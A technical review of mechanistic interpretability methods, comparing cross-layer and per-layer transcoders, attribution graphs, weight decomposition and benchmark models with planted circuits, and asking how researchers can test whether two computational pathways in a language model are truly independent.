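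Writing to many layers also has a legitimate use. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying earlier information or newer information will drown it out. Per-layer transcoders represent this as a chain of nearly identical features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven with only Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read.

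But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may also happen in the original model. If it does, the cross-layer graph hides a dependence between the two kinds of feature.

Cutting the link between two layers can distinguish amplification from a sequence of steps. The behaviour should largely survive the cut if the later layer only strengthens what the earlier one wrote. It should fail, as it does in the XOR network, if the later layer turns an intermediate result into something new. In a language model, researchers can make this cut by path patching the original model.

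### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Lange and colleagues knew the true steps of their toy network, but no one knows those of a language model, so their evidence from real models is indirect. They trained a cross-layer transcoder and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active at a time. Although they trained all layers together in both cases, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

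When the contributions of each layer's features to the most likely next token are added up in Gemma 2 2B, the total grows roughly in proportion to depth with per-layer transcoders. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the total comes from the first two layers.

Shortcuts would produce both results, but legitimate merging of repeated features would also move activity towards the early layers. Lange and colleagues concede that a feature persisting from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past layers 1 to 9.

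Their case study concerns the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In per-layer transcoders, two groups of features appeared to combine to predict "sell". One favours any form of that verb, such as "sold" or "selling", and the other favours present-tense verbs. The tense features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and to none of 20 control prompts. Steering them in the negative direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

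The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the tense features. Its graph connected the features for "sell" mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The other replacement model, by contrast, showed general grammar working alongside memory.

The steering results favour the per-layer account because they show that the tense features can affect the original model's output. They do not prove that the model normally uses these features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may work by lookup here and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

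### Does a missing step matter?

Among several objections from readers of the original post, one reader argued that a single layer can compute the toy function and asked whether the missing step matters if the answers are right. Lange replied that the original model has two steps, so a one-step substitute cannot be faithful, and that the purpose of a transcoder is to help researchers learn how the original model solves the task.

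Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange welcomed the test but regards faithfulness as a stronger requirement than correct predictions. For example, two programs can multiply all numbers correctly even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school.

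This disagreement matters less than it may seem for claims about independent pathways. Such a claim predicts how disabling one pathway affects the other, and the toy transcoder predicts that effect incorrectly even on familiar inputs.

Another objection was that the licence example may show only that one transcoder missed one feature. Lange replied that such omissions are not accidents, because the penalty encourages them, and that more case studies were under way. The penalty is a good reason to expect omissions, but we can't tell from one example how often they occur.

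Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each layer a feature writes to separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is about N instead of √N. They had not tested this, but a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Another suggestion is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts.

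In preliminary work on two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more of its output a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this to suggest that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but a feature that correctly merges neurons from several layers might also resemble each of them less.

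### How quickly the two models diverge

If a replacement model gives the same output as the original, that is weak evidence that it computed the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement for their 18-layer model agreed with the original on the next token 50 per cent of the time. They measured this on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

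*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7 per cent of the time on the study's prompts. The study concludes that a poor replacement cannot explain why it found no circuits of a certain kind in that model. But the XOR transcoder matched every output and still lacked one of the original's steps. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders performed very similarly as replacements in an image model, so output agreement may not reveal which kind has the right steps.

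The correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence in the graph and the effect of ablating it in the original model is more relevant. But it compares ranks, so a graph can score well while misjudging how strong the links are. Ameisen and colleagues also ignored the direction of each effect, so the correlation does not show whether the graph correctly predicts which features rise and which fall.

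In their most direct test of faithfulness, they disturbed the original and the replacement in the same way and compared how later activity changed. The replacement included its error terms, and attention stayed fixed in both models. One layer after the disturbance, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Even the best rescaling of the replacement's response would therefore miss about 36 per cent of the squared size of the original's response (1 − 0.8²).

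Over further layers, the direction of the response gradually became less accurate, and its size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the replacement does not recompute the factors that rescale the residual stream. Per-layer transcoders were about as accurate in direction. Their errors were smaller after one layer, but in the largest versions they accumulated slightly faster over several layers.

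A graph is therefore more reliable about short links than about long pathways. As an illustration, if each layer multiplied the similarity by 0.8, it would fall to about 0.33 after five layers. In the 36+59 case, the claim that an early last-digit feature does not influence a late magnitude feature depends on computation across many layers, and the replacement is least accurate over long spans. Measuring the original model's response at several intermediate stages would show where it departs from the graph.

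*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that interventions offer some protection, because researchers read their effects from the original model. If the replacement model misrepresents the computation, its predicted effects will tend not to appear. But a test can succeed for the wrong reason. In the XOR network, suppressing the lookup feature removes e and g as well as the feature's direct contribution to i. The value of i then falls in the original model, as the one-step graph predicts, but it falls because e and g are gone. Setting e alone to zero would reveal the link that the graph omits.

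### Decomposing the model's own weights

Another approach avoids training a substitute for the layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W of a small language model into simple parts:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part reads activity along one direction, V, and writes along another, U. The parts and a remainder, Δ, add up to the original weights. The method covers attention as well as MLP layers. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, it found about 10,000 parts in regular use, an average of 205 of which mattered at each token position.

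A second network, trained together with the parts, estimates which of them matter for a given text. Training also requires that removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. This is meant to exclude lookup tables, in which each training text has a separate part that gives the right output when used alone. Any parts for other texts that were left in place would interfere with that output. Training enforces the requirement by searching adversarially for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

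For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts that would produce this answer and found six, which form two pathways. Four parts carry information about the princess's gender to the next word through an attention layer. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six parts active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

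The six-part graph shows two parallel pathways to the answer, but it cannot establish that they are independent. When the adversarial search could restore any mixture of the other parts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six parts can produce "her" but cannot suppress competing pathways that favour other words. A search that took such mixtures into account kept 150 parts, and "her" then retained a probability of 0.443 under attack. Any of the additional parts could link the two pathways.

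An ablation in the full model provides some evidence that the gender and verb pathways are separate. Removing the last part of the gender pathway changed the top prediction from "her" to "his", so the model still predicted a pronoun. A double dissociation would also require disabling the verb pathway and checking that the gender information still arrives.

A second example shows how a small graph can make a necessary component look dispensable. The model must close the bracket in "< u, v" and gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing certain layer 1 attention parts from the full model lowered this to 0.015. When the researchers ran only the parts in their graph, removing the same attention parts left the probability at almost 1.

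In the same example, the size of the interaction depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Removing one MLP part in layer 3 lowered the probability of ">" to 0.158, removing another in layer 2 lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The interaction is −0.19 in probability, which suggests a chain or an AND. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of ">" divided by the probability of everything else. On that scale the interaction is about 0.03, so the effects almost exactly add.

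Weight decomposition also has problems with faithfulness. When the adversarial search had 20 steps to find damaging combinations, the output changed only moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but with 320 steps the divergence rose to 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues do not consider complete robustness desirable, because an adversary can combine tiny effects that are normally harmless, but they do not know how much robustness is enough. They also estimate the links between parts from gradients, which can understate an influence that passes through attention, so a link missing from one of their graphs still needs to be tested in the full model.

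## Mixed cases: multi-step recall with a shortcut, and deciding whether to answer

A model can find the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state, or it can go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". When someone asks which sport a person plays, the model has to recall the sport, and some mechanism has to determine whether it answers. Both cases combine parallel and sequential steps, so whether two pathways count as independent depends on which parts a researcher compares.

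### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin" with a probability of 98 per cent. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas and, to a lesser extent, features for "state" activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which make the names of capitals in general more likely. Texas and "say a capital" both raise the logit of "Austin", directly and through "say Austin" features. A shortcut edge also runs from Dallas to "say Austin" without passing through Texas.

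The researchers suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to −2 times their normal activity. The table gives the activity that remained in the other groups.

| Suppressed group | Texas | "Say a capital" | "Say Austin" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0% | 88% | 0% | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| "Capital" | Largely unchanged | At most 5% | At most 5% | Texas 66% |
| Texas | Suppressed | About 100% | 21% | Spread out, Austin 6% |
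| "Say a capital" | At least 91% | Suppressed | 18% | Texas 76% |

The first two rows show a double dissociation between finding the state and preparing to name a capital. The model's answers are consistent with this, since without Dallas it names capitals of other states, and without "capital" it names the right state but not its capital. The answers matter because the patching method guarantees some of the effects on features, and Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answer as their most important validation.

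They then swapped the intermediate step by suppressing the Texas features and activating features from a matching prompt about another place, such as Oakland, while the original prompt still said "Dallas".

| Features put in place of Texas | Strength | Output |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing 66% |
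| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople 93% |

The swaps are the best evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because general damage would not produce the capital of whichever place the researchers chose. Places outside the United States needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this computation.

### What the shortcut carries alone

A successful swap does not show how much of the answer normally depends on Texas. Suppose "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 1 point, with half the lead coming from the Texas step and half from the shortcut. Removing either one leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer stays the same. But if California features replace the Texas contribution of +0.5 with −0.75, the lead becomes −0.25 and the answer changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model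 that every single-component patch can flip a decision even though no single-component ablation does. A patch's effect depends on how much a component's activity differs between the two prompts, whereas an ablation's effect depends on the component's activity on one prompt.

The suppression results don't measure the shortcut either. "Say Austin" kept 21 per cent of its activity when Texas was suppressed and none when Dallas was, which is what a shortcut would produce. But setting Texas to −2 times its activity subtracts three times its usual contribution. If "say Austin" responded linearly and Texas normally supplied a share t of its activity, then 1 − 3t = 0.21, so t would be about 0.26. Switching Texas off would then leave 74 per cent, some of it from "say a capital" and some perhaps from Texas information that the chosen features missed. This calculation is rough because features have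 thresholds, but it shows that the 21 per cent is a poor measure of the shortcut's share.

To measure the shortcut's effect on its own, a researcher could hold the Texas features at their average over prompts about cities in many states, leave the link from Dallas to "say Austin" in place, and record the logit of "Austin" minus that of "Sacramento". Calculating the interaction between the two pathways also requires runs with only the shortcut blocked, with both pathways blocked, and with neither blocked.

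A stricter test would let only the shortcut carry information about Dallas. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes an operation called "isolate" that could do this. It sends the clean representation of an entity through a chosen sequence of layers and replaces the activity of the layers in between with their activity on a counterfactual prompt. If the model still answers correctly, the chosen layers are sufficient. For Dallas, the counterfactual could be Oakland, and the chosen path would have to avoid whatever computes the state.

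The shortcut might also be an artefact, because a cross-layer transcoder can skip intermediate steps that the original model takes. With that reservation, the evidence on the four claims of independence is as follows:

| Claim | Texas and "say a capital" | Texas and the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No feeding | Supported, apart from links the patching could hide | True by definition until they meet at "say Austin" |
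| Separate disabling | Supported in both directions | The researchers suppressed Texas but did not block the shortcut alone |
| Additive effects | Not in probability, because losing either one removes "Austin" | Unknown |
| Separate inputs | Largely, since one starts from "Dallas" and the other from "capital" | No, because both start from "Dallas" |

### Two-step recall in other models

Researchers call the unstated middle entity, here Texas, the bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for it with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether referring to Stevie Wonder indirectly increased the model's internal recall of him, and whether increasing that recall made the model use its stored information about his mother. For some types of relation, more than 80 per cent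 of prompts showed both steps. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Evidence for that step was also stronger in larger models, but evidence for the second was not.

Later in 2024, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* distinguished two ways a model can answer without using the bridge entity. The model may have often seen the starting entity and the answer together in training, as with Dallas and Austin, or it may guess the answer from the relation alone. The paper proposed excluding questions that allow either shortcut.

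*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) replaced the starting entity with one that has a different bridge, and found that the model still gave the original answer to 7.9 per cent of the questions. Those answers probably did not depend on the starting entity. But this test cannot detect a shortcut like the one from Dallas, because replacing "Dallas" also removes the shortcut's input. The figure is therefore not an upper limit on how often models use shortcuts.

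The same study measured how much a better bridge helps. Qwen2.5-7B completed sentences of the form "The person who wrote [a work] died in". At the position where the author should be available, the author's name was among the top ten tokens read out from the model's internal state in at most 0.1 per cent of cases, although the model could name the author when asked directly. Replacing that state in layer 8 with the one the model has when it reads the author's name raised accuracy from 27 to 39 per cent, so a missing or unusable bridge explains some of the failures. Most answers were still wrong with the bridge supplied, which suggests that the second step often fails too. The 27 per cent that were right without the replacement could come from shortcuts or from a bridge stored in a form that this readout misses.

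*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the layer at which each entity becomes readable, by copying a hidden state into another prompt and letting the model describe it. On two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at the starting entity around layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the end of the question around layer 10.1, as expected if the model recalls the facts in sequence. On four-step questions, the answer became readable around layer 4.2, before the first bridge at 5.6.

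Liu and colleagues explain the reversal by proposing that the model first recalls likely answers approximately, and later attention layers select among them. Their interventions suggest that this early recall affects the choice of answer, more so in weaker models and on longer chains. The order alone would be weak evidence, because an entity can be readable in a state that later layers don't use, and a model that guesses the answer early may still reach it later through the chain.

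Interventions on the bridge have worked in other settings. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a vision-language model the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. Changing the model's internal representation of the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica", with the picture and the question unchanged. Across 40 such cases, changing the capital as well gave better control over the answer than changing the country alone. Some information may bypass the country step, or the first intervention may have captured the country incompletely.

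A bridge patch also needs a check for disruption. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) copied the activity of 12 neurons from a first-step question, whose answer is the bridge, Simba, into a two-step question whose answer is Scar. Patches like this flipped the answer in 10 of 11 chains in each of two small models and 8 of 10 in a third. They typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. But setting a different group of neurons to zero lowered the right answer's logit by 5.4 and raised the bridge's by 2.7, without supplying any information about the bridge.

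*The Circuits Research Landscape* reports the same mixture in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, with a Texas step alongside shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin. The mixture therefore occurs in more than one model, but how much each route contributes probably varies with the question. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes work in which models represented the bridge when they reasoned through it, but not on questions prone to shortcuts.

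### Known and unknown names

Interventions on the decision to answer have a longer history. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a small number of active features, to find directions that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent attributes for unknown ones.

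Lindsey and colleagues traced how such signals act in Haiku. They asked "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." Batkin is made up, and the model began a refusal with a probability of 99.7 per cent. Sport-related features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features outweighed them. These seem to be active by default, because features for the dialogue format activate them. "Unknown name" features add to their activity. Without the dialogue format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

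When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for him lead to "basketball". They also activate "known answer" features, and both groups inhibit the refusal. The activity of the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features was at most 10 per cent of what it was for Batkin. The researchers then pushed each group up or down, by multiples of its highest normal activity:

| Group changed | Batkin | Jordan |
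|---|---|---|
| None | Refusal 99.7% | Basketball 99.9% |
| "Can't answer" | Down 10×: chess 39%, tennis 11.5% | Up 20×: refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
| "Known answer" | Up 5×: chess 51%, refusal 9% | Down 20×: words such as "Hypothetical" |
| "Unknown name" | Down 20×: chess 88% | Up 20×: basketball 99% |

When the researchers remove the refusal for Batkin, the model guesses, so it was already computing something to say while it refused. When they increase the activation of the refusal features for Jordan, "basketball" keeps a third of the probability. Both results are consistent with parallel pathways that compete at the output.

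The results in the last row are harder to interpret. Activating "unknown name" did not make the model refuse the Jordan question at any strength that left the model working. The large multiples needed elsewhere also suggest that the features capture only part of the mechanism, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. When they suppressed "known answer", "basketball" disappeared from the leading outputs. The refusal may have displaced it, the large intervention may have damaged the model, or the "known answer" features may themselves contribute to recall. Recording the "say basketball" features during the intervention would help distinguish these explanations.

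### Recognition without recall

A model can recognize a name without recalling the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. Asked about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, Haiku replied that it could not name a paper. It still declined to give a title with the "known answer" features at five times their normal level, but at fifteen times it credited him with a work called "The Batson Principle".

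*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found the same separation across model sizes. Small models distinguished familiar from unfamiliar entities, but only larger models recalled the facts. Some models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes even though unfamiliar names could be identified almost perfectly from their internal activity. So recognition can also fail to affect the decision to answer. The larger Gemma-4-12B linked the two to some extent. It refused in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 obscure real ones, but also for 7 of 42 well-known ones.

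Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether a model's decision to answer can change while its knowledge stays intact. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the internal state against a refusal direction turned most refusals into made-up answers but did not change answers that had been correct. Pushing the opposite way made the model open with refusal phrases, but only about a third of those openings became full refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the internal state gave the same rate, so the direction seems to control how the reply begins, at a point close to the output. The model refused only questions about events after its training cutoff, so the test provides little evidence about whether recognising a name is independent of recalling facts about it.

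The recall and recognition pathways are unlikely to be independent earlier in the network, because both start from the entity's name. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found single neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one entity. Suppressing one of these neurons erased the model's recall of facts about that entity but not about others. If such a neuron also feeds recognition, suppressing it would both remove the fact and trigger a refusal, even though neither pathway feeds the other.

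"Parallel" therefore fairly describes only the middle of this computation. The name feeds both recall and the decision, so their inputs are not separate. The decision pathway is itself a sequence, in which recognition inhibits the default refusal. The effects on the right answer should not add either, because the model needs both the fact and inactive refusal features. It remains plausible that recall and the decision don't feed each other between the name and the output, and that a researcher can disable them separately there. The experiments on Haiku support this only partly, because they did not track how each change to the decision affected recall.

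### Pathways that work by silencing others

The decision pathway is easy to miss in an attribution graph for the Jordan question. Suppose the "can't answer" features receive an input of +5 from the dialogue format and −6 from the "known answer" features. The total is −1, below a threshold of 0, so the "can't answer" features are inactive. Their edges to the output are therefore zero, and the graph omits them, along with the route from "known answer" to the output that passes through them. Yet if a researcher removes "known answer", the input rises to +5 and the model refuses.

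The omission may not show up in the error nodes, because the transcoder may reproduce the model's activity perfectly. Someone who read only this graph could conclude that "basketball" depends on recall alone. The same omission could hide a link between two pathways that look parallel, if one acts by keeping part of the other inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts. The researcher builds graphs for both the Jordan and the Batkin question and lists the features active in at least one of them. The list includes the "can't answer" features because they are active on the Batkin question. The researcher can then add them to the Jordan graph by hand and trace what keeps them below their threshold. Here, the trace shows inhibition from "known answer" and from the Jordan features.

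This works only if the researcher already suspects what kind of feature is missing, because that determines which second prompt to use. It also misses any feature that is inactive on both prompts. The two prompts may also differ in unintended ways. The Jordan and Batkin prompts share a first name and a question, but they differ in how famous the person is, how the surname splits into tokens, and whether there is any fact to recall. A third prompt about a familiar name with an unknown fact, like the one about Karpathy, helps separate recognition from recall.

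Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching without a second prompt, by ablating active features and looking for inactive ones that switch on, which they describe as "one ablation away" from being active. This search could miss a feature that several others inhibit. If "known answer" and the Jordan features each contributed −6 against the default of +5, removing either one would still leave −1, and only removing both would activate the refusal.

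Studying the transcoder's weights across all prompts does not fully avoid the problem. A natural way to filter out weights the model never uses is to keep only links between features that are active together. But that filter would discard effective inhibitory links, because when one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are almost never active together.

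## Tests on models whose internal structure is known

Nobody knows how often researchers are wrong when they conclude that two pathways in a model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku are independent, because there is no known answer to check against. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that researchers have often judged circuit-finding methods by whether they recover circuits that people worked out by hand, such as the IOI circuit. But people can get those circuits wrong too. The alternative is to test the methods on a model whose structure someone chose in advance.

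### Compiled programs and trained copies

The software tool Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, which carries out the program step by step. This transformer is very different from an ordinary model because most of its weights and activations are zero and no two features share the same dimensions.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Before training, they assigned each step of the program to an attention head or MLP layer. During training, they replaced one step's value with its value on another input, made the same replacement in the assigned component, and penalised the transformer if its output differed from the program's. Components without an assigned step could still carry out part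 of the computation, so they added a second penalty for cases where replacing the activity of an unassigned component changed the output. The 16 models in their main evaluation passed both checks on all validation inputs.

On these 16 models, a search called ACDC, which removes links one at a time and keeps those that matter, recovered the planted links better than Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask to select components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, mostly on hand-made circuits, had found no clear difference. The new result may be partly due to how the models were made, because their gradients are unusually small, which puts gradient-based methods such as Subnetwork Probing at a disadvantage.

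The planted structure is also uncertain. Swapping or averaging a component's activity affected the output only if the component was part of the planted circuit, but setting the activity to zero affected the output for some other components too. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, although the result may instead reflect a problem with zero ablation, which has a poor reputation. Both penalties also depend only on the output, so training does not prevent pathway A from changing pathway B's activity as long as the output stays right. A model could therefore contain a link that its program lacks, and a test of independence that detected the link would appear to be wrong.

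### Programs with almost no interactions

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction INT in the 129 compiled Tracr programs from the InterpBench repository, not in the trained copies. In 99 programs, its absolute value was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

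Tracr gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables the program specifies for it. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses another variable that differs between the two inputs, for example when it compares two counts.

These programs are an easy test. INT is 0 for each component of a simple sum or chain, +1 for a branch of an AND and −1 for a branch of an OR, provided that both branches differ between the inputs. The 99 programs therefore contain no working AND or OR that a method could misread, and each component gets the same score from noising as from denoising. A method that succeeds on these programs may still fail on GPT-2 small, where several heads interact strongly with the rest of the model.

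### Models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) let training choose the algorithm but forced most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and single channels) that could still do the task with all other nodes fixed at their average values. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

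Zero weights matter for claims of independence because if no chain of nonzero weights leads from A to B, A cannot affect B except through the shared rescaling of the residual stream. Their main advantage, according to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, is that they rule out interference from virtual weights that the model does not use. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

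One of the circuits, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, would make a good test case. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double from single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The two neurons are in the same layer, so neither can affect the other, but the model needs both to produce the right answer. The circuit is therefore a parallel AND whose branches read the same token. A sound set of tests should find that the neurons are not linked, that they share inputs, and that their effects do not add.

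Knowing every weight in a model is not the same as knowing its algorithm, and pruning can produce a circuit that the model does not use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, used two-layer models trained on simple stories. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed a nonsense rule with more than 95 per cent accuracy, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

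In another experiment from the replication, the model had to choose the pronoun that matches the first name, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The prompts used for pruning always paired a male and a female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required accuracy, and many of those produced circuits that used only this second rule. The original model chose the right pronoun for 81 per cent of prompts with two names of the same gender, where the second rule always fails, so it must rely mainly on the first. Someone who found a circuit for each rule in different runs could easily mistake them for two redundant pathways. The replication set removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages, which may have made its circuits less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues.

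### One network, many explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then listed every circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted the neurons in each of these 85 as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

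Interventions also left more than one candidate. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons whose activity could stand for each algorithm's intermediate values. They counted a match only if swapping those values between inputs always had the same effect on the network's output as on the algorithm's. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

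Explanations that agree on every input can disagree about what is parallel. Let n be true unless a and b are both true. Then XOR can be written in either of these ways:

a XOR b = (a OR b) AND n

a XOR b = (a AND n) OR (b AND n)

In the first, the parallel steps "a OR b" and n feed into an AND. In the second, n feeds into two later steps, whose outputs feed into an OR. Both produce the same right answers, so a model's accuracy alone doesn't show which one it uses.

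This problem affects some claims about pathways more than others. The effect of suppressing one set of neurons on the activity of another doesn't depend on how researchers label the two sets. The observation that the magnitude features stayed mostly intact for 36+59 therefore holds even if the explanation isn't unique. But the claim that the model computes the sum by these two pathways does require a unique explanation, because another grouping of the features might pass the same tests and contain a link between its groups. Researchers should decide what belongs to each pathway before testing, then try other reasonable groupings.

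The test for circuits was lenient because it required a circuit to be sufficient but not necessary. Also requiring that the network fail without the circuit would exclude some candidates. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would exclude the rest, and question dismissing a completely different explanation because it has one more node. They also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps to control it.

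Circuits found in language models are unstable too, though these models are very different from tiny networks trained on XOR. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found that small changes in the prompts or settings produced very different circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They recommend repeating the search on resampled sets of prompts. A researcher who claims there are two pathways could then report how often both reappear and how often a link appears between them.

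### A calibration experiment

Researchers could measure how often a test of independence is wrong by planting several arrangements of pathways in many models and counting the errors. In the table, A and B each have an activity of 1 in the intact model and 0 when ablated.

| Arrangement | Output | Does A feed B? | B's activity without A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A + B | No | 1 | 0 |
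| Chain | B, which copies A | Yes | 0 | −1 |
| AND | ReLU(A + B − 1) | No | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) | No | 1 | +1 |
| Weak cross-link | A + B, where B = 0.9 + 0.1 × A | Yes | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The experiment would have three steps:

1. Train perhaps 100 transformers for each arrangement, from different random starts. The InterpBench method would need an extra penalty on B's activity, which must not change with A in the sum, the AND and the OR, and must change by the planted amount in the other two.
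2. Have people who don't know the arrangement run each test on each model: ablation in both directions, the interaction, path patching and an attribution graph.
3. Count two errors separately, a verdict of "independent" where a link exists and a verdict of "linked" where none does.

Even a test that made no errors in 100 models could have a true error rate of about 3 per cent. The weak cross-link is the hardest case. Suppose the interaction varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. With 900 prompts, the standard error of its mean is 0.033, so the true value of −0.1 is three standard errors from zero. A researcher who counts only results more than two standard errors from zero would miss the link in about one run in six. Repeating the experiment with links of different strengths would show the weakest link each test can reliably detect, and would let researchers replace phrases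 such as "mostly intact" with numbers.

Planting a structure by swapping activity and then testing it by swapping activity risks circularity, because both steps may miss the same things. For short pathways, researchers can avoid this by putting A and B in heads of the same layer, which cannot feed each other. For longer ones, they could fix at zero every weight through which A might reach B, but this would bring back some of Tracr's artificial tidiness.

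Parts of this experiment have been done. Chen and colleagues planted a sum, an AND and an OR in a one-layer transformer with two heads, using essentially the formulas in the table. With noising, ACDC and a method that trains a mask over the links each found only one branch of the OR, and a gradient-based method found neither. With denoising, the same happened with the AND. Because the two heads share a layer, the model could not contain a chain or a cross-link. Chen and colleagues tested which links each method finds, not whether it leads to the right verdict on independence. For transcoders, the hand-built XOR network in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* contains one planted chain. Nobody seems to have planted a weak cross-link or counted false verdicts of independence across many models.
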